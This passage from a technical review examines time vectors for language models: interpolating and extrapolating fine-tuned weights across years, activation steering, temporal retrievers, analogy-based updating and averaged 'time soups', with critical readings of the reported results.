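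The tweet results show the same dependence more clearly, since every partial swap roughly doubled perplexity or raised it further. The parts of a fine-tuned model adapt to one another, and mixing parts from two models disrupts this adaptation. Interpolation moves all the weights by the same fraction, which may be why it doesn't cause this problem.

### Interpolating between the first and last year

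To fill a gap between an earlier period $j$ and a later period $k$, Nylund and colleagues add a weighted average of the two time vectors to the base model. The coefficients sum to one, so the base model's weights cancel out:

$$\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\tau_j+(1-\alpha)\tau_k=\alpha\theta_j+(1-\alpha)\theta_k.$$

This is ordinary weight interpolation between two fine-tuned models. An $\alpha$ of 1 gives the earlier model and 0 gives the later one. Nylund and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 and tested the resulting models on the years in between (2013–2015 for news and summaries, 2016–2019 for party classification). The table gives average scores for T5-3B. The "right year" row uses a model fine-tuned on the test year.

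| Model | News perplexity | Summarisation | Party classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 68.86 |
| Last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 69.67 |
| Midpoint | 13.77 | 38.86 | 77.65 |
| Best $\alpha$ for each test year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 79.41 |
| Right year | 13.65 | 42.36 | 83.41 |
| Share of gap closed by midpoint | 37% | 8% | 58% |

The last row shows how much of the gap between the better endpoint model and the right year's model the midpoint closes. It closes more than half of the gap on party classification but almost none of it on summarisation. On news, the better endpoint has a perplexity of 13.84 and the right year's model has 13.65, and the midpoint closes 0.07 of this 0.19 gap, or about 37%. This lowers perplexity by only 0.5% because the gap is very small.

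The row for the best $\alpha$ shows better results, with 47%, 41% and 71% of the three gaps closed, but these figures are not a fair estimate of what someone could achieve in practice. Nylund and colleagues picked $\alpha$ separately for each test year using that year's scores, which someone with a real gap in an archive would not have.

Choosing $\alpha$ separately for each year can also produce a gain without any useful interpolation. Suppose the earlier model scores 40 on the first missing year and 36 on the second, while the later model scores 36 and 40. Each averages 38, but choosing the better model for each year gives 40. The same effect may explain much of the rise from 38.86 to 40.11 on summarisation, where Nylund and colleagues found that mixing improved scores little compared with the differences between test years. The midpoint avoids this problem because it uses the same $\alpha$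 for every year, but a comparison with the model for the nearest available year would be useful.

The best value of $\alpha$ depended on how close the target date was to each endpoint. When interpolating between the 2012 and 2016 models, giving more weight to the 2012 model worked best for 2013, and giving more weight to the 2016 model worked best for 2015. The improvement over the endpoint models was generally largest in the middle years. Interpolating between January and December models from the same year gave a similar pattern, with an even mixture working best around the middle of the year.

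### What else could explain the gain

This order is good evidence that mixing two models is related to time, but weaker evidence that the models along the line correspond to particular years. The 2012 model does better on 2013 data than the 2016 model does, so one would expect the best mixture for 2013 to contain more of the 2012 model, even if no point on the line resembled a model trained on 2013 data.

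Some of the gain may also come from averaging itself, regardless of the years involved. Earlier experiments with model soups found that averaging models fine-tuned on the same data can improve them. One could measure this effect by training two models on 2012 data with different random seeds, averaging them and testing the result on 2014. Nylund and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they had only one seed per year.

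The midpoint also tends to be closer to the base model than either endpoint is. If two time vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$, their midpoint has $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ times that length. With a similarity of 0.5, it is about 13% shorter. Being closer to the base model could help if fine-tuning had pushed the models too far towards their own years, especially if T5's pretraining data already included text from the years in between. Shrinking a single year's vector by the same amount would be a useful control.

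The gains in party classification have another likely explanation. Because the balance between Republican and Democratic tweets reversed between 2015 and 2020, the two endpoint models are biased towards opposite parties. Averaging their weights could partly cancel these biases, which would help in years when the parties were more evenly balanced, even if the averaged model captured nothing about how people wrote in 2017. This explanation also fits the very small gain on summarisation, which has no classes to balance.

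### Moving activations instead of weights

Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, found more direct evidence for this explanation. They used the T5-small models that Nylund and colleagues had released but left the weights unchanged. Instead, they changed the activations, the numbers that a network computes inside its layers while processing a text. For a model trained on year $s$ and tested on year $t$, they averaged a layer's activations over unlabelled texts from each year and subtracted:

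$$v_{s\to t}=\bar h_t-\bar h_s.$$

They then added this "steering vector", multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the layer's activations for every test text:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v_{s\to t}.$$

This requires no training beyond the original classifier, and 100 to 200 texts were enough to estimate the averages. Shin and colleagues tested it on three classification tasks and chose $\alpha$ using validation data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For the last column, they weighted the steering vectors by a separate classifier's estimates of each text's date.

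| Task | Best $\alpha$ | No steering | Steering, date known | Steering, date estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of a paper | 1 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Party of a tweet's author | 3 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Publisher of a news article | −2 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 79.3 |

Individual pairs of years gained up to 19.2%, mostly when the two years were far apart, but the average gains were small. For news publishers, the gain of about half a point amounts to one article in a test set of 213. Precise dates were apparently not very important, since steering worked about as well with estimated dates as with known ones, even though the date classifier was right less than half the time.

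The negative coefficient for news publishers is more surprising. It means that the best result came from moving the activations away from the test year and towards the training year. Shin and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of change:

- **Label shift** is a change in how common each class is. To test it alone, they kept the texts' period the same and removed examples of one class. Steering towards the test data helped.
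- **Vocabulary shift** is a change in the words people use. To test it alone, they kept the class proportions the same and changed the year. Steering towards the training year could help, probably because it made new texts look more like those the classifier had learned from.

The party and conference data have large label shifts, while the news publisher data is balanced in every year. This fits the signs of the best coefficients. The first test also shows that this kind of steering can raise accuracy even when there is no difference in time. The result only partly carried over to GPT-2, where the two tasks with label shifts behaved similarly but news publishers did not.

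Shin and colleagues also interpolated. If $v_{t\to t+d}$ is the steering vector for a gap of $d$ periods, their estimate for $j$ periods after the start is simply the same fraction of it:

$$\hat v_{t\to t+j}=\frac{j}{d}\,v_{t\to t+d}.$$

These shortened vectors reduced misalignment in the intermediate periods, much as vectors made from those periods' own text did. This gives some support to the idea of a gradual path through time, but a steady change in class proportions could produce the same result, and that would show much less than a smooth change in language and events. If the share of Democratic tweets rises steadily from year to year, half the total correction is about right halfway through.

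Time may not correspond to a single direction in a model's weights. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates which year a model treats as the present, both by asking it directly and by looking at which verb tenses it uses for different years. Editing the weights could shift either estimate, but an edit that shifted one did not carry over to the other.

### Models trained one year after another

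In *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series*, Dong, Lyu and Ke (2024) criticise time vectors because the base model was already trained on text from many periods. They avoided this by training a model with 110 million parameters from scratch on scientific papers published up to 2008. They then continued training it on one year of papers at a time, from 2009 to 2020, saving a copy after each year. The result, AnnualBERT, is a chain of 13 models, whereas Nylund and colleagues' yearly models all branch off from the same base.

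Dong and colleagues reduced the models' weights to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The years lay along a smooth, parabola-like curve, and for most layers the two dimensions captured over 60% of the variation between years. Dong and colleagues interpret the curve as a sign that the weights change systematically as science develops.

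However, the picture would look much the same if each year's training had moved the weights in a random direction. Each model starts where the previous one stopped, so models from neighbouring years are bound to be close together. For 13 points on a random walk through a high-dimensional space, principal component analysis also produces a parabola, and the first two components capture about 77% of the variation. The curve is therefore not evidence that the weights follow the content of the papers.

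Dong and colleagues also tested interpolation by averaging pairs of models from either side of 2014 and comparing the results with the real 2014 model. The pairs ranged from 2013 and 2015 to 2008 and 2020. The tasks were identifying a paper's main field, its subfield and whether it crossed fields. For each task, the language model turned abstracts into lists of numbers, and a separate classifier learned the task from 1,600 labelled examples.

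All six averages did about as well as the real 2014 model. They seemed to get slightly worse as the gap between the two years grew, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Replacing the 2008 model with random numbers made the results much worse, which shows only that averaging with an unusable model worsens the results.

This experiment doesn't test a real gap, though its results look like stronger support than Nylund and colleagues found. The later model in every pair had already trained on the papers from 2014, because the chain passes through that year. The separate classifier also learned from labelled abstracts, so it could make up for features that didn't suit the year. On the subfield test, later models generally did better on older abstracts than models from those years, so matching the 2014 model doesn't require anything specific to 2014. The experiment does show,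 however, that averaging models up to 12 years apart on the same chain still produces a working model.

### Interpolated retrievers

Time vectors are also used in search. A retriever turns a question and each document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers best match the question's. If a collection contains several versions of the same article, an ordinary retriever may return one from the wrong year. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, fine-tuned two versions of a retriever called Contriever, one to prefer documents from the December 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia and the other to prefer those from December 2021. They subtracted Contriever's original weights from each version's to get two time vectors, then interpolated between them.

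They tested the result on questions about 2018 to 2021, using a collection with documents from all four years. Only some of the questions included the date. The score, nDCG@5, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first five results. The best mixture in each row is the one that scored highest on that test, with the 2021 model's share in brackets.

| Questions | 2018 retriever | 2021 retriever | Midpoint | Best mixture | Original Contriever |
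|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, date stated | 30.8 | 19.8 | 28.9 | 33.9 (0.2) | 29.7 |
| 2020, date stated | 21.7 | 24.6 | 32.5 | 32.6 (0.4) | 31.3 |
| 2019, no date | 30.8 | 28.3 | 33.8 | 34.7 (0.4) | 31.0 |
| 2020, no date | 22.1 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 33.1 (0.7) | 31.0 |

In every row, some mixture beat both endpoints, and the best mixture for questions about 2020 had a larger share of the 2021 model than the best mixture for questions about 2019. If position on the line matched the calendar exactly, the best shares would be about 0.33 for 2019 and 0.67 for 2020. The results for questions without dates come close to this. As the share of the 2021 model increased, the documents the mixed model returned shifted gradually from earlier to later years. This is the clearest support among these studies for a gradual path, because it shows a change in which period's text the model returns and not just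 in its score.

The practical benefit is smaller than the comparison with the endpoints suggests. Biasing a retriever toward 2018 or 2021 made it much worse on some other years, so part of the gain from interpolation only reverses this loss. Kim and colleagues also tested mixtures whose shares were set in advance from the calendar. Averaged over three training runs, these scored 30.6 on questions that stated the year 2020, slightly below the original Contriever, but beat it by 2.1 to 3.4 points on the other three groups. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose retriever about 73 times as large, was clearly better on both groups of questions about 2020, scoring 36.3 and 35.9.

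Kim and colleagues also report that interpolation can match or beat a retriever trained directly on the middle period. However, the yearly scores in that comparison, including the 42.47 listed for the best mixture, are averages over questions about 2018 and 2021, the two years used for training. The yearly results include no retriever trained on 2019 or 2020, so we can't calculate how much of the gap interpolation closes, as we can for T5.

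A monthly version of the test gave less regular results. Kim and colleagues interpolated between retrievers for January and December 2023 and tested them on questions from June. When the questions stated the date, the best mixture had a December share of 0.6 and scored 32.9. The two endpoints scored 29.4 and 29.6, and the original Contriever scored 33.0. Without dates, the best December share was 0.9, even though June is near the middle of the year, and an equal mixture scored almost three points lower than the December retriever alone.

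Wikipedia is also an easier test of filling a gap than news. A December 2021 snapshot contains articles about the events of 2019 and 2020, so the later retriever had trained on text about the missing years, though not on the versions of the articles from those years.

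## Reaching later periods: analogies and extrapolation

Interpolation needs a model on each side of the target period, so it can't reach past the latest available data. The alternatives depend on whether any text from the later period exists. Someone may want to update a party classifier trained on 2015 tweets for use in 2020, when new tweets are plentiful but unlabelled. Building a model for next year's news is much harder, because there is no text from that year and it has to be predicted. Papers often call both problems "generalising to the future".

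### Updating a task model with unlabelled text

For the updating problem, Nylund and colleagues used the analogy that Ilharco and colleagues had tried with Amazon and Yelp reviews, with two years in place of the two websites. Let $j$ be the old period and $k$ the target period. The time vector $\tau_j$ comes from labelled data, while $\tau_j^{\text{LM}}$ and $\tau_k^{\text{LM}}$ come from fine-tuning the base model to predict raw text from each period. The estimate for the missing vector is

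$$\tau_k \approx \alpha_1\tau_j + (\alpha_2\tau_k^{\text{LM}} - \alpha_3\tau_j^{\text{LM}}).$$

Suppose the toy model has a 2015 party vector of (0.4, 0.2, 0), and training on raw tweets gives vectors of (0.1, 0.3, 0) for 2015 and (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) for 2020. If all three coefficients are 1, subtracting the 2015 raw-text vector from the 2020 one leaves (0, 0, 0.5). Adding this difference to the 2015 party vector gives an estimated 2020 party vector of (0.4, 0.2, 0.5). The estimate keeps the weight changes learned from the 2015 labels and adds only the change in the raw-text vectors.

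One sentence of the paper describes the method as using "only unlabeled data from *j*". This must be a slip, because making $\tau_k^{\text{LM}}$ requires text from $k$, and the paper's summary refers to unlabelled data from the target times. The method also needs a round of fine-tuning for each new period. Its practical appeal is that one new raw-text vector could update every task model that shares the base model.

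Nylund and colleagues used news vectors to update a 2012 summarisation model to each year from 2013 to 2016, and Twitter vectors to update a 2015 party classifier to each year from 2016 to 2020. Updating by analogy improved on the old model in both tasks, and the improvement grew with the distance between the years. T5-large and T5-3B improved more than T5-small, which gained nothing on party classification. On that task, T5-large did worse than the unedited classifier for 2016 and 2017, but better for 2019 and 2020. Results on two further classification tasks were similar, with some inconsistencies.

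### How much the search contributed

These results depend on how Nylund and colleagues chose the coefficients. They tried $\alpha_1$ from 0.6 to 2.2 in steps of 0.2, and $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 324 combinations. They scored every combination on the target year and reported the best one. As with the Yelp analogy, this requires labels from the target period, which someone facing the problem in practice would not have. The results therefore show that a good combination exists, but not that anyone could have found it before those labels were available.

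The search also allowed combinations that are hardly analogies. With $\alpha_2 = 0.6$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.1$, the raw-text part of the toy example becomes (0.05, 0.15, 0.3). Most of what the two years share no longer cancels, so the edit is close to adding the target year's raw-text vector.

Nylund and colleagues tested two simpler versions to see which parts of the analogy mattered. One set $\alpha_3$ to zero, which adds the target year's raw-text vector without subtracting the old one. The other set both $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ to zero, which only rescales the old task vector. The full analogy generally did best, especially over long gaps, but both simpler versions often improved on the old model. They call the improvement from scaling alone surprising, since scaling a 2015 vector adds no information about 2020.

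Part of the result follows from the search. The nine values of $\alpha_1$ include 1, which gives the original model, so the best of the nine can never score below the original on the same test. The full analogy has no such guarantee, because its smallest values of $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are 0.1, but it tries 36 times as many settings, so it is more likely to find one that scores well by chance. If the settings differed only by random noise, the best of 324 would on average be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best of nine. Neighbouring settings give similar models, so the analogy's real advantage from the larger search is smaller, but it still has one. A fair comparison would fix the coefficients in advance, or tune them on one pair of years and test them on another.

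The shift in the balance of labels that Luu and colleagues found also complicates the party classification results. General tweets from 2020 carry little information about how many of a dataset's political tweets come from each party. But almost any edit that happens to weaken the 2015 classifier's Republican lean should raise its score on 2020, and a search over hundreds of edits scored on 2020 labels would tend to find one. The summarisation gains can't have this cause, so they are better evidence that the raw-text vectors carry something useful.

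### The same analogy in larger models

T5 is small and old, but others have tried an edit of the same form on newer models. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the difference between the instruction-following and base versions of Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. With all coefficients at 1, this is the temporal analogy in another order:

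$$\theta_{3.1} + (\theta_{3.0}^{\text{inst}} - \theta_{3.0}) = \theta_{3.0}^{\text{inst}} + (\theta_{3.1} - \theta_{3.0}).$$

The right-hand side is an old fine-tuned model plus the change in the base model. No search over coefficients was involved. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | Llama 3.0, instruct | Llama 3.1, base | Llama 3.1, base + old difference | Llama 3.1, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
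| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82.4 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

Lin and colleagues mainly compare the edited model with the new base model, and by that measure the gains are large. For someone updating an old model, the first column is more relevant. Compared with the old instruction-following model, the edit changed five of the six scores by at most 1.3 points and raised the sixth by 6.7. The edited model therefore kept the old skills but gained little from the new base. The results for languages were similar. A Turkish fine-tuning of Llama 3.0 scored 43.2% on a multilingual knowledge test, and so did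 Llama 3.1 after the edit. The score for Malagasy rose from 30.8% to 32.3%.

Lin and colleagues tested the limits of such a transfer in a more controlled experiment. They took five snapshots from the pretraining of one model, OLMo 2 7B, and fine-tuned each on the same maths data. The fifth snapshot scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% after. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the fourth snapshot to the untuned fifth snapshot gave 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning it directly. Adding the changes from the first snapshot gave 19.6%, far worse than leaving the model unchanged. Lin and colleagues conclude that the transfer works best when the two models are linearly connected. All five snapshots came from a single training run, so a common origin did not guarantee a successful transfer.

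Small adapters can fail in the same way. *Heirloom* (2026) studies how to keep a phone's model personalised when the manufacturer replaces the base model. It tested starting further training from the old personal adapter instead of the manufacturer's new one. This lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with labelled retraining and by 5.1 points with *Heirloom*'s proposed method. The new base model's internal signals differed from those the old adapter had learned to correct.

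Anyone who has text from the target period can also train on it directly. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), further pretraining on recent news substantially improved OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 1B on questions about events after their cutoffs, but helped Llama models only a little. Accuracy on questions about earlier events held steady or rose in five of six models, and the new knowledge persisted after later fine-tuning. Most of the benefit came within the first third of the training. Because the analogy also requires training on the same kind of text, continued pretraining is the baseline it needs to outperform.

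### Predicting a period with no data

In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan and colleagues used no text from the target period. At each point in time, they had only the weights of the models trained so far, $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_t$, and had to produce weights for a period $\delta$ steps ahead. Each model started from the previous one and trained only on its own period's data. The simplest option is to keep using the latest model, $\theta_t$, and they compared this with three edits.

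Averaging mixes the past models using non-negative coefficients that sum to one:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i\theta_i.$$

The coefficients can be equal or give more weight to recent models. Downscaling multiplies all the weights of the latest model by a number slightly below 1:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \alpha\,\theta_t, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

This shrinks the model's weights towards zero, not towards the base model as shortening a task vector would. The idea is that weights grow during training and larger weights tend to make a model overconfident about the present.

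Extrapolation continues the line through the two latest models:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between them. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the weights as a smooth function of time and follows their current slope. If $\Delta t$ is one month, an $\alpha$ of 1 repeats last month's change and an $\alpha$ of 0 keeps the latest model. A negative value between −1 and 0 goes back towards the previous model. An $\alpha$ of −0.5, for example, gives the midpoint of the two, so this formula includes a simple form of averaging.

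### Choosing settings from the past

Madaan and colleagues also wanted to choose $\alpha$ without using future data, which they accuse earlier work of doing. Their procedure picks the $\alpha$ that would have worked best for the previous forecast. Suppose it is the end of March, and one weight was 1.0 in January, 1.2 in February and 1.5 in March. The January and February models predict a March weight of $1.2 + 0.2\alpha$. One tries several values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one whose model does best on held-out March data. If that value is 0.5, the forecast for April is $1.5 + 0.5\times0.3 = 1.65$. In May, one repeats the procedure with April's data.

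This is how anyone would have to use such a method in practice, and it assumes that the step that worked last time will work next time. The reported settings for downscaling fit the rule less well. The factor was about 0.957 for T5-small and about 0.988 for T5-large in every month, so it can't have been chosen afresh each month. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about downscaling's small advantages.

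### What the forecasts achieved

The news tests used monthly data from 2012 to 2016 and two models, T5-small and T5-large, which have 70 and 770 million parameters by Madaan and colleagues' count. The models predicted the text of articles or wrote summaries, and each forecast was scored on the following 12 months. On both tasks, averaging and extrapolation usually did worse than the latest model. Downscaling was the only edit that did not hurt performance, and it lowered perplexity slightly.

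In a yearly version of the summarisation test, the latest T5-small had an average perplexity of 7.58 over the next two years, compared with 7.56 for the downscaled model and 9.27 for the extrapolated model. In the second year alone, the downscaled model scored 7.59 and the latest model 7.66. If the two years count equally in the average, the downscaled model must have been slightly worse in the first year. Downscaling seems to reduce accuracy slightly at first and improve it slightly later, changing perplexity by less than 1% either way.

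The other tests came from Wilds-Time, a group of datasets with dated examples, and used smaller networks suited to each dataset. Yearbook has American school portraits from 1930 to 2013, and the task is to predict the gender recorded for each pupil. HuffPost has news headlines to sort by topic, arXiv has paper titles to sort by field, and FMoW has satellite images to sort by land use. The forecasts covered the next ten years for Yearbook, three for HuffPost and six for the other two. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

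| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Downscaling | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Averaging | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| Training on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |

Elastic weight consolidation trains on new data while penalising changes to weights that mattered for old data. It was slightly ahead on Yearbook and far behind on satellite images. Training on all past data came out ahead only on satellite images, by half a point. Downscaling made no visible difference on any of the four datasets. No method consistently beat the latest model, and extrapolation did worse than the latest model on all four.

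With a step $\alpha$ near zero, extrapolation would have matched the latest model, so with a good choice of $\alpha$ it should never score 20 points lower. The step that best predicted the present from the past must often have been wrong for the future.

For news summarisation, Madaan and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ using validation data from the future, but this did not reveal a dependable step size either. The best value changed from month to month. It was often between 0 and 1, which is a smaller step forward than last month's change, or negative, which is a step back towards the previous model.

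A simple model shows why this can happen. Suppose each month adds a steady trend of size $d$ to a weight, plus a random shift of typical size $\sigma$ that reflects only that month's news and disappears the next month. The difference between two months then contains the trend and two of these random shifts. For a forecast one month ahead, the step with the smallest expected squared error is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{d^2-\sigma^2}{d^2+2\sigma^2}.$$

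The best step equals 1 only if there is no noise. It is 0.5 if the monthly shifts are half as large as the trend, 0 if they are as large, and −1/3 if they are twice as large. This is only an illustration, because real weights are not independent of one another, but it shows that a real trend can be useless for extrapolation.

Madaan and colleagues tried to average out the noise by learning a single typical change from all past pairs of models. They also let the size of the change grow with the forecast distance. The variants' perplexities differed from one another by less than 1%, and the forecasts remained worse than the latest model.

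Shin and colleagues saw similar instability when they extrapolated activations in the released time-vector models. They measured the average shift over one period and multiplied it by $j$ to reach $j$ periods ahead. Accuracy occasionally collapsed, but sometimes it was higher than with the shift measured from the target period's own text.

### Sequential training and restarting

Nylund and colleagues restart from the base model for every period. Madaan and colleagues compared this with their own sequential fine-tuning, which gave lower average perplexity on later news for every method. Sequential fine-tuning also kept models for neighbouring periods close together. In two-dimensional plots, the sequential models followed smooth paths, while the restarted ones were scattered.

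They conclude that sequential training is necessary for extrapolation but not sufficient. The smooth paths are weak evidence of a predictable trend because, as with AnnualBERT, a chain of models looks smooth even if every step goes in a random direction. The better perplexity could also come from more training data, since a model trained sequentially on three years of monthly data has seen about 36 times as much news as one trained on a single month.

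Restarting causes problems because different weights can represent the same function. Madaan and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the relation between inputs and output follows a cubic curve over time. A linear model has only one best set of weights, so its weights follow the curve and extrapolating them works well. A small neural network fits each period just as well, but many different sets of weights can produce the same fit. Extrapolating those weights gave forecasts that drifted away from the real ones. Starting every model from the same pretrained network reduces this problem but does not remove the randomness of each training run.

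### How far the two papers conflict

Nylund and colleagues report success with future years and Madaan and colleagues report failure, but they tested different things:

| | Temporal analogy | Straight-line extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text from the target period | Yes | No |
| Labels from the target period, used to choose coefficients | Yes | No, except in one diagnostic test |
| Starting point for each period | Base model | Previous period's model |
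| Model to beat | Oldest model | Latest model |

Madaan and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to access to future data. Their diagnostic test suggests that the raw text matters more than the labels. Even when they used future data for tuning, the best step along the straight line was often shortened and sometimes backwards. The analogy uses a vector made from the target period, so there is no need to guess its direction. They did not test the analogy, so their results don't refute it, but the results do show that Nylund and colleagues' result is not evidence that past weights alone can predict later ones.

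The results also depend on the baseline, since a 2012 model is easier to beat on 2016 summaries than a model trained on 2015 data. The 2012 model is the right comparison if labels stop that year, but a user who gets new labels every year would already have the 2015 model. Scores are also hard to compare across the two papers, because Nylund and colleagues judged summaries by ROUGE-L, which Madaan and colleagues consider too sensitive to exact wording for this purpose.

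Newer papers report more promising results for predicting without future data. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) fine-tunes one model per period while limiting how far the weights can move. It then projects the path of the weights forward along a few main directions and averages the models, giving more weight to those closest to the projected point. This outperformed earlier methods by up to 69% across seven benchmarks. The approach is more cautious than extrapolation because the result is still a mixture of existing models. But given Madaan and colleagues' findings, beating other forecasting methods shows little, and the method should be judged against the latest model. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) extends such tests to models of up to 8 billion parameters by forecasting small LoRA corrections instead of all the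 weights.

### Extrapolating along training steps

Extending a line through past weights works well in one setting, where the line follows training steps instead of dates. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems such as maths questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more probable. This takes many steps that each use a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to skip some of them.

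Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, saved models throughout such training and fitted a straight line to each weight. In their main run, the line explained more than 70% of the variation for over 70% of the weights. They then predicted later models from two earlier ones:

$$W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \beta\,(W_{t_1}-W_{t_0}), \qquad \beta=\frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}.$$

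With models from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose as the target step increased, peaked around step 900 ($\beta = 3$) and then fell. Errors in the estimated slope grow with distance, so the best $\beta$ differs between tasks and has to be tuned on validation data.

Alternating real and predicted steps controls these errors. In one schedule, Wang and colleagues trained for 20 steps, extended the resulting direction by 100 steps, and repeated. This reached 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, 6.1 times fewer than the 1,100 that ordinary training needed. A more cautious schedule of 100 real and 100 predicted steps reached 40% with 1.6 times fewer real steps.

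In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduced the noise before extrapolating. For each table of weights, they found the single direction that accounts for most of the movement so far, fitted a line to the progress along it and ignored the rest of the movement. From the first 15% of a 500-step run, they predicted a version of Qwen3 4B that scored 85.6% on the MATH test, compared with 85.5% for the fully trained model. With 20% of the run, the predicted 8B model scored 87.4%, compared with 88.5% after full training. For a smaller model, fitting a cubic polynomial instead of a line reduced accuracy at step 300 from 70.1% to 0.2%.

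Even here, extrapolating too far fails. The 8B model predicted from the first 50 steps scored 84.7% at step 500, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, well below the 73.9% it had before any training. Using 125 steps instead raised the score at step 1,000 to 85.6%. For the 4B model, the longer window made the prediction worse, and it scored only 50.9% at step 1,000. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) disputes the assumption that the change is linear. It found that the main direction changes non-linearly during training with LoRA, and trained a separate predictor to follow it.

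### Why dates are different from steps

The goal stays the same within one training run because each step uses problems from the same collection and the same rule for scoring answers. A change that helped at step 300 is therefore likely to help at step 400. Wang and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes a fixed distribution of problems. Under that assumption, they show that if the weights don't move too far, each update stays close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of the successful answers at the start. If the problems change during training, they expect the weights to follow, at best, a series of separate straight segments.

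With time vectors, the data change at every step, and that change is what we need to predict. How a model changes from February to March does not determine what happens in April. A gradual shift in vocabulary might continue, but extrapolation could not produce a name that first enters the news in April. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which extrapolates between models trained to write code, argues that extrapolation has a clear meaning only if the two models share a starting point and differ in one controlled respect. Models trained on different months of news do not meet the second condition, because the months differ in topics, people, events and style all at once.

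The kind of training may matter too. Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noisy rewards, which let only the most frequent patterns accumulate. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is how researchers make time vectors, a straight line explained only 43% of the variation in a typical weight, compared with 85% in the main reinforcement-learning run. The supervised run also used a learning rate a thousand times as high, which may account for some of the difference. But adding noise to the supervised training raised the figure to 58%, which supports their explanation.

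A training run also provides far more models to extrapolate from. Wei and colleagues had one from every step, while yearly collections often provide ten or fewer. Researchers can also test a predicted model for step 900 today on the same kind of problems, then correct it with a few steps of real training. They can't test a predicted model for next year's news until next year, when the text for training a better one will also be available.

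## Combining many periods in one model

The edits described so far adapt a model to one period at a time, but someone who works with documents from several years needs a single model that handles all of them. Nylund and colleagues tried to build one by averaging all the yearly models for a task. They call the result a time soup. This would be convenient if it worked, because one could train each year's model separately and add the next year's model to the average later.

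### Time soups

The uniform time soup is the plain average of the yearly models. The greedy time soup works like an ordinary greedy soup, except that a year can enter more than once, which gives it more weight. Nylund and colleagues compared both soups with the best single-year model and with a model trained on all the years' data shuffled together. These are the average scores of T5-small over all years:

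| Model | News perplexity | Summarisation | Party classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-year model | 34.45 | 38.95 | 71.0 |
| Uniform time soup | 34.70 | 33.05 | 60.8 |
| Greedy time soup | 34.45 | 38.95 | 72.0 |
| Training on all years | 29.17 | 40.07 | 78.5 |

The uniform soup did worse than the best single-year model on all three tasks. The greedy soup beat that model by one point on party classification and scored the same on the other two tasks, apparently because no second year was added to the soup.

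### Why averaging falls short of joint training

Nylund and colleagues conclude that a good multi-year model doesn't lie between the single-year models, where any weighted average of them must lie. Their evidence is that when they trained the T5-small model on one month after another, its cosine similarity to every yearly vector fell after more than 12 months of data. If training on more years moved a model towards the average of the yearly models, its similarity to the later years should have risen. For example, the average of five equal-length vectors that have cosines of 0.5 with one another has a cosine of 0.77 with each of them. The model must therefore have moved in directions that the yearly vectors don't share.

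Much of the gap probably comes simply from the amount of training. For a single full-batch step, averaging the yearly vectors gives the same result as joint training, as the gradient account predicts. But over a whole run, a yearly news model is trained on 47 million tokens and the all-years model on about 235 million, so joint training takes about five times as many steps. Averaging five short runs doesn't add up their progress. In the example above, the average is only 0.77 times as long as each yearly vector, so the soup is closer to the base model than any single-year model is.

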